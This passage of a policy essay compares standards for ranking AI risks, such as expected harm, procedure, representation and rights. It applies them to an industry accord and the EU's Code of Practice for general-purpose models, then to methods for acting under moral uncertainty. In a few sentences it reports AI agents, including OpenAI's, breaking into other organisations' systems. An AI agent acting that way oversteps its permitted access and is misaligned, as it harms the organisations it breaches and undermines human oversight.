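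Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides overlook a third possibility, that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and harmful to AI safety. They think AI amplifies existing dangers such as cyberattacks and pandemics. They accept that governments invest far too little in protecting against these dangers, and even that the possibility of agents disabling much of the internet deserves study, but they reject the further claim that AI poses an existential risk. They also doubt that Coxon's many supporters coordinated, since people in the field had been anxious for months and eager to speak.

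If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, putting extinction first would be a mistake that did not result from capture, so exposing anyone's motives would not correct it. The claim that the warnings do harm is less certain. By their own account, the summer's hacks received far less attention than Coxon did. The accord came within weeks of his resignation, and it mostly names dangers they consider real. Talk of extinction may therefore have helped produce some action, so far modest, on hacking and biosecurity, although the hacks themselves and Amodei's appeal also contributed.

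### How each standard judges the accord

The accord does badly by the procedural standard. The signatories had no mandate to set safety priorities for the public, they gave few reasons, and outsiders cannot read the audits or appeal. The accord takes no power from Congress or the courts, so it is not a usurpation, and either could still impose stricter rules. Publishing the audits and having Congress vote on the four layers would remove most of the objections without changing any of the controls.

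Under the expected-harm standard, the accord is probably worth having. If the controls and audits cost the six companies $120 million a year, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by 1.2 percentage points. The main uncertainty is what would have happened without the accord. Even weak controls are a gain if Congress was not going to act, but the accord could increase expected harm if it reduces pressure for a law that would have worked much better.

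A longtermist would welcome the monitoring of models during training, when a dangerous system might first appear, but would be troubled that the accord does not limit the pace of development or specify a level of danger at which a company must stop. Companies are most likely to break a promise without penalties when they believe they are about to win the race, which is when a longtermist would think keeping it matters most.

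The accord fails the representation standard, since the people at risk from the models had no part in writing it. Trump says the Super Intelligence Force will deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. That could improve representation if these groups can change the force's report. Workers have less reason for hope, because the force will refer effects on jobs to the Department of Labor, which is not represented among the force's leaders.

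A defender of the rights-based standard would first object that the organisations whose systems the agents entered are known victims with a claim to repair and compensation, and the four layers provide neither. Clayton's demand that Anthropic help the organisations its agents had affected is closer to what this defender wants than anything in the accord. The defender would also object that the list of dangers omits people whom AI systems unfairly reject or monitor, and that a company could pass every audit while continuing to wrong them.

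## The EU Code of Practice, on which the standards disagree

Unlike the White House Accord, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has a basis in legislation. The AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, calls for codes that help companies comply with it. Thirteen experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. During drafting, they removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The drafters cited the Act's definition of systemic risk to justify the change, while rights groups accused them of giving in to American technology companies.

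### What the Code adds to the AI Act

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of these if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, such as its number of users. The drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have such models, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the March 2025 draft by staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

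The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the Code turns them into procedures. Companies can choose whether to sign. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties, which takes much more effort. The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still break the Act, although the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these companies, might hesitate to punish it.

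For each risk on the mandatory list, a company must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. For any other risk, the company has to take these steps only if it decides the risk is systemic.

### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale to the companies and people who use products built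 on the models.

Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, makes clear that the legislature had more than catastrophes in mind. Its examples include weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, but also major accidents, disinformation, harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.

The difficulty is the phrase "specific to". A weak model can't help anyone design a nerve agent, so that danger is specific to advanced capabilities. But much simpler programs can discriminate. Amazon gave up on one it had built for hiring in the 2010s because it marked down women's CVs. Someone who reads the phrase strictly will say that advanced models didn't create this risk, even if they make it worse.

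### Four versions of the list

Accounts of the Code disagree about when the drafters created a lower tier of risks and what became of it. The drafts show a less steady decline than critics describe:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
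| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Companies must consider it |
| Privacy | Optional | Companies must consider it | Optional | Companies must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse imagery and intimate images made without consent | Undecided | Companies must consider them | Optional | Companies must consider them |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also required companies to treat the use of models to automate AI research as a risk. Companies "may identify" other risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters had not decided what to do about abusive imagery and asked readers for advice.

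The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made automated research part of the risk of loss of human oversight. It also required companies to commit to considering privacy and abusive imagery when they looked for further risks, a firmer duty than before.

In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy and abusive imagery. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, note that companies also no longer had to define levels of risk for anything outside the four mandatory categories. Without such levels, a company has not decided in advance when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

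In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues kept the four categories but restored a duty to look beyond them. Companies must compile a list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, abusive imagery, environmental damage and concentration of power. They then decide which of these are systemic, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. If a company finds that its new model is as biased against older applicants as its last five models were, it might conclude that the bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities and stop there. If it finds that the bias grew as the model improved, it should probably carry out the full assessment.

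The November draft already had a lower tier, which the December draft strengthened, although Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report with the campaign group LobbyControl, dates the tier to December 2024. Birhane and colleagues' allegation of a steady weakening fits the March draft but not the whole history. However, the final Code did not fully restore these protections, because discrimination never returned to the mandatory list.

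### The drafters' reasons

The drafters relied mainly on the strict reading of "specific to". They also thought other rules dealt better with the harms they had made optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief by a digital-rights group, quotes them naming the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, EU data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. An AI system is a finished product with a model inside it, such as a tool for screening CVs. The tool's maker knows which jobs it is for and what happens to a rejected applicant, but the model's provider may never learn that the tool exists.

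A more practical argument was that companies already had safety frameworks they could adapt. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter of March 2025 from groups including ARTICLE 19 and the children's charity 5Rights, answers that nearly all of these frameworks ignore human rights and child abuse imagery. A list that fits what companies already do is easy to comply with but may change little.

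The legal argument is stronger but doesn't explain the timing. The December draft had already given "specific to high-impact capabilities" as a criterion for the list, along with whether a risk was internationally recognized and whether there were ways to assess it. Discrimination passed this test in December and failed it in March, although the Act had not changed. The drafters may have looked more carefully the second time. They had warned in December that they were short of time and would probably make significant changes.

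### The argument from reach

Eight negotiators of the Act, seven of them current or former members of the European Parliament, protested to the Commission in March 2025. They held that widespread use can make a risk systemic even if the model has no unusual capability, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues and the joint letter explain.

Scale might matter, as an invented example shows. If a biased model in one company's hiring tool caused five unjust rejections a year, the same model in tools used by 1,000 companies would cause 5,000. Each employer would see only a handful of rejected applicants and might never notice a pattern, but the provider could find the flaw once and correct it for everyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares such models to car engines, which regulators test without waiting for each manufacturer to put one in a car.

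The Act supports this view in one respect. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk because it has very many users. It would be odd to give a company extra duties because of its model's reach and then let it ignore the harms that result from that reach.

CDT also went through the laws that were meant to fill the gap:

| Law | Why CDT thinks it falls short |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Many products built on powerful models are not "high-risk", and a product's maker must reduce only those risks that it can address through the product's design or information |
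| Data-protection law | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

Even on the strict reading, some discrimination may qualify. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for current models, the bias grows with capability.

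The critics are right about the Act's purpose, but the wording of Article 3(65) gives the drafters some support. It treats "reach" as a reason why a risk has a significant impact, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Requiring companies to examine discrimination case by case, as the final Code does, is therefore a reasonable reading of an awkward definition. Its weakness is that the company that would have to pay for the assessment is the first to judge each case.

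### Who had access to the drafters

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in some way. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), they included representatives of member states and international observers. Model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend, and participants said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

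The best evidence of influence on the list is that Google and Microsoft each sent member states a confidential paper asking, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional item, and the next draft made it optional. Carpenter and Moss would accept this as evidence that the companies wanted the change and acted to get it, but would also ask whether it would have happened anyway. The drafters had a legal reason for the change that didn't depend on the companies, and nobody has published a record of how they reached their decision.

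Companies could also pressure the Commission by refusing to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati argue that officials had come to treat signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which gave companies leverage over its content. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government added to the pressure with a letter opposing the Code.

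The process became less open towards the end. Participants sent their last comments in late March, and the drafters then worked on the final version in private. Nemitz and Oueslati write that by June the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that had helped the AI Office. One of these consultancies, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner. An academic who studies conflicts of interest told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict.

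### What companies gained

Google and Microsoft evidently thought it worth asking for testing for discrimination to become optional. The change reduced the testing they had to do. Also, if a company never measures its model's bias, a claimant's lawyer has no results to demand.

But Hugging Face objected to three of the four risks that remained mandatory and wanted them moved to the optional list. It found no good evidence that current models create new biological dangers or play a major role in spreading misinformation, and it called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It feared that large companies would be able to produce test results that looked relevant, while small developers with open models would struggle to show that they had done enough. If so, the list may favour large companies over small ones, which is closer to Stigler's original idea of capture than to the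 complaint that the rules are too weak.

Companies probably gained more on copyright. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance on risk assessment was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The March draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of data from other parties with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about that status. The money at stake was large. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over pirated books.

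The drafters also dropped numerical targets but tightened reporting duties in exchange, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). One target in the December draft was for companies to define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they identify. The December draft had also encouraged companies to publish their safety documents, but CDT found that the March draft required publication only where it was necessary for dealing with systemic risk. An outsider who doubts a company's finding that its model's bias is not a systemic risk may therefore be unable to check it.

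### From the Code to the Omnibus

The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it (EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). Businesses had been pressing for a delay to the Act itself. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission refused at the time.

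It later changed its mind about part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The law also added bans on abusive imagery. The resulting timetable is itself a ranking of risks:

| Date | What takes effect |
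|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
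| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the extra time for older models as a separate concession.

The timetable affects the drafters' argument that other laws would deal with the harms they had made optional to assess. The argument is now stronger for abusive imagery, since an outright ban does more than an assessment by the model's provider. It is weaker for discrimination because the rules for hiring tools, which were supposed to apply from the same day as the Commission's powers over models, will now come 16 months later. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on older equality and data-protection law. Whoever revises the Code will know this timetable, which the drafters could not have known in March 2025.

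### Whether the shorter list prevents more harm

Someone who counts expected harm will have few objections to the four mandatory risks. The Delphi experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and loss of control has become harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, sixteen months after Hugging Face compared that risk to science fiction. The Code also makes companies decide in advance how much capability would be unacceptable, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, so they can't easily lower their standards just before a launch.

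None of this shows that discrimination should have come off the list, because a company can assess five risks instead of four. The decision depends on what a fifth mandatory assessment would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose ten companies would each spend €3 million a year on it, or €30 million in total. Suppose also that tools built on their models screen 20 million job applications a year in the EU and unjustly reject 0.1% of them. If each of these 20,000 rejections costs the applicant €5,000, the total loss is €100 million a year. The assessment would then be worth its cost if it prevented at least 30% of these rejections.

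These figures are invented, but they show that the most important fact is how much bias a provider can find and remove without knowing how its customers will use the model. Tests of the model alone can reveal prejudice against a dialect, but not bias that comes from an employer's own records of past hiring. If most discrimination is of the second kind, the drafters were right to leave it to the makers of hiring tools. The Omnibus has strengthened the case for including discrimination, because until December 2027 fewer other rules will prevent the same rejections.

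A fifth assessment would also be harder to justify if it took people away from more valuable work. Testing for bias and testing for help with biological weapons require different specialists, so they compete mostly for money and managers' attention. In comments on the November draft, Hugging Face had the opposite worry, that effort spent on speculative categories would leave better-documented risks short of resources. If a few years of tests for manipulation or biological risk never changed a company's decision to release a model, the expected-harm standard would favour dropping that category from the mandatory list.

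A longtermist would approve of the final list, with reservations, because it includes weapons and loss of control, the most likely ways for AI to cause irreversible harm. But concentration of power, which could also last for a very long time, appears only among the risks that companies must consider. The use of models to speed up AI research, a separate category in November 2024, is now listed as one of several possible causes of loss of control. A longtermist would turn against the list if companies' tests gave false reassurance about the most serious dangers.

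### Whether the drafters kept to their mandate

The thirteen drafters were unelected and got their authority from the Act, so under the procedural standard it matters whether they carried out the task the legislature set. Drafters can fail this test by dropping a duty the law imposes or by adding one it doesn't. If the strict reading of Article 3(65) is correct, the December draft was the one that went too far, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had some basis for complaining that the Code exceeded the Act.

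Under the Act, codes of practice are meant to help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks, so the drafters' job included choosing a list but not changing the definition. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that the legislature must settle the essential elements of a law itself. The drafters seem to have recognised the difficulty when they suggested in December that parts of the list might belong in guidelines from the AI Office, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same for all companies, including those that don't sign the code.

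The negotiators' protest is useful evidence of what they meant, but it doesn't settle how the Act should be read. Parliament and the member states voted on a text, and many who voted for it had no part in the negotiations. If eight negotiators could correct the text afterwards by letter, companies could reasonably ask why anyone should rely on the published law. But the eight came from several parties and the Spanish government, and they agreed on a reading that fits the purpose stated in Article 1 of the Act, which includes protecting fundamental rights.

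By this test, the March draft was hard to defend because it let companies disregard risks named in the Act without examining them. The final Code is easier to defend, since it leaves out no category of harm in the definition and the Commission and member states approved it. The privileged access in the last months still counts against it. The drafters had published explanations for many of their earlier changes and invited responses, but participants could not respond to the final text before publication.

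This verdict would change if the Court of Justice held that reach alone can make a risk systemic, because the final Code would then be too narrow, however openly its drafters had worked. Someone who thinks that a law's purpose should prevail over its wording will reject the verdict and side with the negotiators even without such a ruling.

The Omnibus does better by the same standard, even though it probably does more to delay protection against discrimination. Parliament and the member states passed it themselves, and voters can hold them responsible. Critics can call it a bad law, and may show that companies lobbied for it, but they can't say that anyone rewrote the legislature's decision.

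### Whether the people affected had a voice

The number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. In the large online meetings, public-interest groups had to submit questions beforehand, and other participants voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. A member of ARTICLE 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the groups could not write comments or speak without a slot, and could react to a speaker only with emojis. The groups' only dedicated workshop came after the March draft, when organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

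Yet the campaigners partly got the change they most wanted. Between March and July the drafters restored the duty to consider discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human-rights group that had protested in March, describes the final version as progress. The negotiators' protest may have mattered more than the campaigners', but the campaigners were not simply ignored. The signatories of the joint letter included The Future Society and Pour Demain, think tanks that work on the governance of advanced AI, so the dispute was not simply between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms.

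The process still fails the representation standard, because companies could make their case in private and at length while everyone else had to compete for a few minutes to speak. Rejected applicants had only rights groups to speak for them, and most had no say in choosing those groups. The missing workshop minutes could change this judgment. The separate meetings would be easier to justify if companies discussed only how to run tests and what they would cost, but harder to justify if companies argued over which risks should count.

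Someone could also reject the verdict by arguing that the companies deserved more time because only they would have to follow the Code. As with the summits, that justifies consulting them on procedures but not letting them help choose the risks.

### Whether discrimination can wait

A defender of the rights-based standard would reject the March draft outright because it allowed companies to leave the rights of identifiable people out of their assessments. She would find the final Code better but still inadequate, since a company can examine discrimination, decide that it isn't systemic and do nothing more.

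However, the Code never gave anyone a right to complain or to claim compensation. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool has a claim mainly against the employer, under equality law that the drafters couldn't change. When discrimination came off the mandatory list, she lost a chance that somebody would find the bias before it affected her. That chance is closer to a reduction in risk than to the repair of a wrong, so her claim to it is weaker.

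The defender can reply that a provider takes part in wronging people if it sells recruiters a model that it knows marks those people down for their dialect. A provider that declines to test the model may do the same harm without knowing. If the rules excuse ignorance, they give providers a reason not to test. On this view, the duty to test is part of the provider's own duty not to wrong people.

Her verdict would change if other laws reliably protected the same people. For abusive imagery, they may do so from December 2026 if regulators enforce the bans. For discrimination in hiring, she wouldn't know until December 2027, and in the meantime she would want the next version of the Code to make the assessment mandatory. She might also come to think that only the employer who uses a biased tool can wrong an applicant, not a supplier who doesn't know of the bias. In that case the drafters left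 the duty with the right people, and she should object instead to the legislators who postponed it.

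## How to act without knowing which standard is right

The EU Code of Practice had to give discrimination a place by July 2025, although people who apply different standards still disagree about where it belongs. Officials often have to divide staff and money by a deadline, before anyone has settled whether expected harm, fair procedure, representation or rights should come first.

### Moral uncertainty

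Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off on balance. They still don't know whether to impose it, because they don't know how to weigh future people's interests against those of present people, and more climate science wouldn't settle that.

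MacAskill and colleagues think people should be at least moderately unsure about most contested moral questions. Ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about almost everything else. In psychological studies, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs that way, but there is little reason to expect people to be less overconfident about them.

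Moral doubt can affect what a person should do even when she has a best guess about which view is right. In one of the book's examples, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. She should order the risotto, because only the foie gras might be a moral mistake. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject this reasoning. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident she is in it. They may be right, but that doesn't help an official who can't tell which view is true.

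Jane's choice is easy because one dish is at least as good on every view she takes seriously. An agency's choice between two staffing plans would be just as easy if they protected the public from catastrophe equally well and one also cleared a backlog of discrimination complaints. Usually, though, the plan that does best under one standard does badly under another.

### One agency and three staffing plans

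The director of a hypothetical agency with 100 staff is considering three plans. Plan A would assign 90 people to catastrophic risk, plan B 50, and plan C 10, with the rest working on present harms. The table shows the director's credence in each standard, meaning how confident she is that it is the right one. It also shows how good each plan would be if that standard were right, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

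| Standard | Credence | Plan A (90 staff) | Plan B (50 staff) | Plan C (10 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.4 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Procedure | 0.2 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Representation | 0.1 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Rights | 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| **Expected score** | | **48** | **65** | **50** |

The procedural scores are the least reliable because that standard depends on how the agency chooses a plan, and the agency hasn't chosen one yet. The scores of 30, 60 and 50 are only a guess at what a fair procedure would endorse.

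The simplest rule is to follow the standard in which the director has most confidence. That is expected harm, so she would choose A. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule "My Favorite Theory" and reject it, partly because it depends on how people label their beliefs. If the director listed the ordinary and longtermist versions of the expected-harm standard separately, with a credence of 0.2 each, the rights-based standard would become her favourite. She would then have to switch from A to C, the opposite extreme, even though her beliefs had not changed.

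She could avoid the labelling problem by choosing the plan most likely to be best. A is best with a probability of 0.4, and B and C with 0.3 each, so she would choose A again. But this rule ignores how bad A is if she is wrong, and A scores zero under the rights-based standard.

To take that into account, she can multiply each score by her credence in the standard and add up the results. For B this gives (0.4 × 70) + (0.2 × 60) + (0.1 × 70) + (0.3 × 60) = 65, well ahead of the other two. MacAskill and colleagues call this maximising expected choiceworthiness and use it as their default rule when the scores are comparable. They argue that people should treat doubts about morality like doubts about facts. Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. Each of two drugs would cure one disease completely but kill a patient who had the other, while a third would almost cure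 either. The doctor should give the third, even though she knows one of the others would work better.

### No common unit

The sum of 65 assumes that a point under one standard is worth as much as a point under another. A longtermist would dispute this, since the expected-harm scores leave out nearly all the people who could ever live. If she multiplies those scores by *k*, the totals for A and B become

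A = 40*k* + 8

B = 28*k* + 37

A overtakes B once *k* is greater than 29 ÷ 12, or about 2.4. That is a tiny adjustment for a longtermist, whose count of the people at stake can be thousands of times larger, which is how vast stakes come to dominate a decision. But a defender of rights can also make C win by multiplying the rights-based scores by anything above 2.25. An absolutist, who considers violating a right infinitely wrong, could dictate the result even if the director gave his view only a 1% chance of being right.

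These people agree on the facts and share the same credences. They disagree about how much a gain by one standard should count against a loss by another, and it is hard to see what could settle that. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory of rights that forbids killing one person to save fifty with a utilitarian theory that requires it. Nothing in the two theories seems to show under which one the stakes are higher.

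MacAskill and colleagues show that using a case on which two views agree to convert one scale into the other can fail, even when the views are closely related. A utilitarian counts each year of life equally, while a prioritarian gives more weight to people who have had less. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, and a drug would give a patient nine more years, the exchange rate between the two scales depends on the patient's age. For a 16-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

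Another approach uses only the order in which each standard ranks the plans. The standards that rank B above A have a combined credence of 0.6, and those that rank B above C have 0.7, so B wins both pairwise votes. Multiplying the expected-harm scores by a million wouldn't change this result, because the plans would stay in the same order.

The book has a similar case, in which a judge must decide whether to convict an innocent man, order a retrial or acquit him and set off a deadly riot. On her credences, conviction is narrowly the most likely to be right, but the retrial is certain to be at least second best, and MacAskill and colleagues think she should order it. But they don't accept pairwise voting as a general rule, because with more options, becoming more confident in a moral view can change the winner to an option that this view ranks lower. They prefer the Borda Rule, which gives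 a plan one point for every plan ranked below it and weights the points by credence. In the agency's case, B gets 1.3 points, C 0.9 and A 0.8.

Rankings also discard the size of the differences between plans. B beats C by 60 points under the expected-harm standard and by only ten under the procedural standard, but a ranking treats both gaps as one step. When the distances between scores are meaningful within each standard but the standards share no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores so that every standard has the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. This gives each standard equal influence before the director applies her credences. Across these three plans, B gets 0.46, C −0.09 and A −0.37.

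A longtermist will object that giving each standard an equal say hides her main point, that far more depends on catastrophic risk. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if two theories have no common unit, there is no fact about which has more at stake. That reply is good if no such unit exists, but if one exists and nobody has found it, the longtermist may be right.

### Bargaining between standards

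The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which delegates for each moral theory negotiate (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*). The more credence a theory has, the more power its delegates have.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from the mathematician John Nash to work out what the delegates would agree on. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each delegate gets if the talks fail. To score a plan, one takes its gain over that point under each standard, raises each gain to the power of one's credence in that standard, and multiplies the results. The delegates would agree on the plan with the highest score.

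Suppose that if the talks failed, each delegate would get the lowest score in her row of the table: 10, 30, 20 and 0. B's gains are then 60, 30, 50 and 60, and its product is

60^0.4 × 30^0.2 × 50^0.1 × 60^0.3 ≈ 51

Plans A and C both get zero, because each leaves at least one delegate with no gain. The lack of a common unit doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling the expected-harm scores would multiply every plan's product by the same number.

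The main objection concerns the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. In wage talks it might be a strike, but nothing happens when imaginary delegates fail to agree, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge in an earlier draft (2019) of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The disagreement point therefore has to be chosen, and the choice can determine the result. If the agency already follows plan C and would continue with it, the rights delegate will refuse to move to B, because her score would fall from 100 to 60. If the agency already follows A, the expected-harm delegate will refuse to move to B. In both cases, bargaining keeps the agency's existing plan in place.

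Another possible disagreement point is a lottery. The director would pick a standard at random, in proportion to her credences, and adopt the plan that scores highest under it. This would select A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%. The lottery's average score is 64 under the expected-harm standard, 45 under the procedural one, 47 under the representation one and 48 under the rights-based one. B scores higher than the lottery under all four, so people who accept only one standard should prefer B to the lottery, whichever standard they accept. This is a strong argument for B because it doesn't require an exchange rate between the standards' scores, but someone with the power to impose A or C has no reason to accept a lottery as the alternative.

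The result can also depend on whether the delegates settle one decision at a time or many at once. A rights delegate might accept fewer investigators this year in return for stronger powers to compensate victims, but only if both are negotiated together. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By the published version, they thought it an open question.

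### Splitting resources among worldviews

An organisation can divide its resources among the views it takes seriously. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker he co-founded, did this. For example, some people think chickens have almost no moral significance, and others think they matter a good deal. Whether to spend money on farm animals or on people depends heavily on who is right, and Karnofsky didn't expect to find out soon.

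Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for splitting its money. Splitting can do the most expected good if each further dollar spent on a cause achieves less than the one before. People with different values would also probably agree to split the money if they had to choose a rule before knowing which of them would end up with most of it. And an organisation with staff in many fields can change direction more easily if it changes its mind.

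One way to set the size of each share is to give each theory resources in proportion to its credence, an approach Plant (2022) examines in *Wheeling and dealing*. In the example, a representative of the expected-harm standard would control 40 of the agency's staff, and a representative of the rights-based standard 30. If each representative divided their staff according to their favourite plan, catastrophic risk would get 36 + 15 + 3 = 54 people. If they also took account of what the others were doing, the expected-harm representative would assign all 40 of her staff to catastrophic risk, and the rights representative would assign all 30 of hers to present harms. The other two representatives could then bring the overall split to 50:50, which is plan B.

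The main objection is that credence may be the wrong basis for setting shares, because a standard can be quite likely to be right but offer few good ways to use 30 more people. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, also considered the total value at stake under each worldview, but comparing those totals requires the missing exchange rate. Two of the four standards also don't fit the method well, since someone who cares only about fair procedure or representation has no preferred AI risk to put her share toward.

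Splitting also assumes that half a team can do roughly half the work. If testing a frontier model before release takes 60 people, plan B might fund only 50, who would never finish a test in time. A grant-maker can leave such work to others, but a national agency may be the only body with the legal power to do it.

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, call the choice between present harms and existential threats a "false dichotomy" that governments can resolve by assigning different kinds of harm to different public institutions. This is sensible, because each institution can hire the specialists it needs, and no director can quietly move staff from one kind of harm to another. But the legislature still has to decide how much money each institution gets, so the dispute over priorities moves from agency staffing to the national budget.

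### Whether an official may act on her own credences

All these methods start from somebody's credences, in this example the director's, and the choice depends on them. Suppose she keeps 0.2 for procedure and 0.1 for representation and divides the remaining 0.7 between expected harm and rights. B has the highest expected score if her credence in the rights-based standard is between about 0.11 and 0.45. A scores highest below that range, and C above it. Two equally conscientious directors could therefore run the same agency in opposite ways, and the public would have no say in which one it got.

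Officials have good reason to be careful about acting on their own moral views, because their authority comes from the law and not from their moral insight. A judge who is 30% confident that a statute is unjust is not allowed to cut the sentence by 30%. Similarly, if the legislature has told an agency to answer every discrimination complaint, its director must keep enough staff to do so, however confident she is in each standard.

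Most laws leave an official some discretion, and she can't use it without judging what matters. If she says she only follows the numbers, she is in effect treating the expected-harm standard as certainly right. She would do better to make her uncertainty public so that other people can argue with it.

Publishing the range is probably better still. If the director explains that B ranks first for anyone whose credence in the rights-based standard is between 0.11 and 0.45, she no longer asks the public to accept her own figure of 0.3. People with quite different moral views can check whether their credences fall inside the range. They can also dispute the scores, which affect the result as much as the credences do.

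### Letting a fair procedure decide

A natural reply is that the director shouldn't do these calculations at all. People disagree about the standards, so the decision should be made by a legislature or through some other fair procedure, such as one that meets Daniels and Sabin's four conditions.

The reply itself adopts one of the contested standards. A defender of rights can ask why a majority may vote to ignore a rejected applicant's claim. Someone who counts expected harm can point out that voters rarely reward preparation for disasters. And whoever designs the procedure has to decide who takes part, which assumes a view about representation.

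The reply is more convincing about who should decide than about what makes a decision right. People can accept a legislature's authority for different reasons. Someone who wants to prevent the most harm may notice that an agency achieves little if it changes course with every new director. A defender of rights may hold that people have a right to an equal say in the rules they live under. Both will probably still resist a lawful vote that crosses certain limits.

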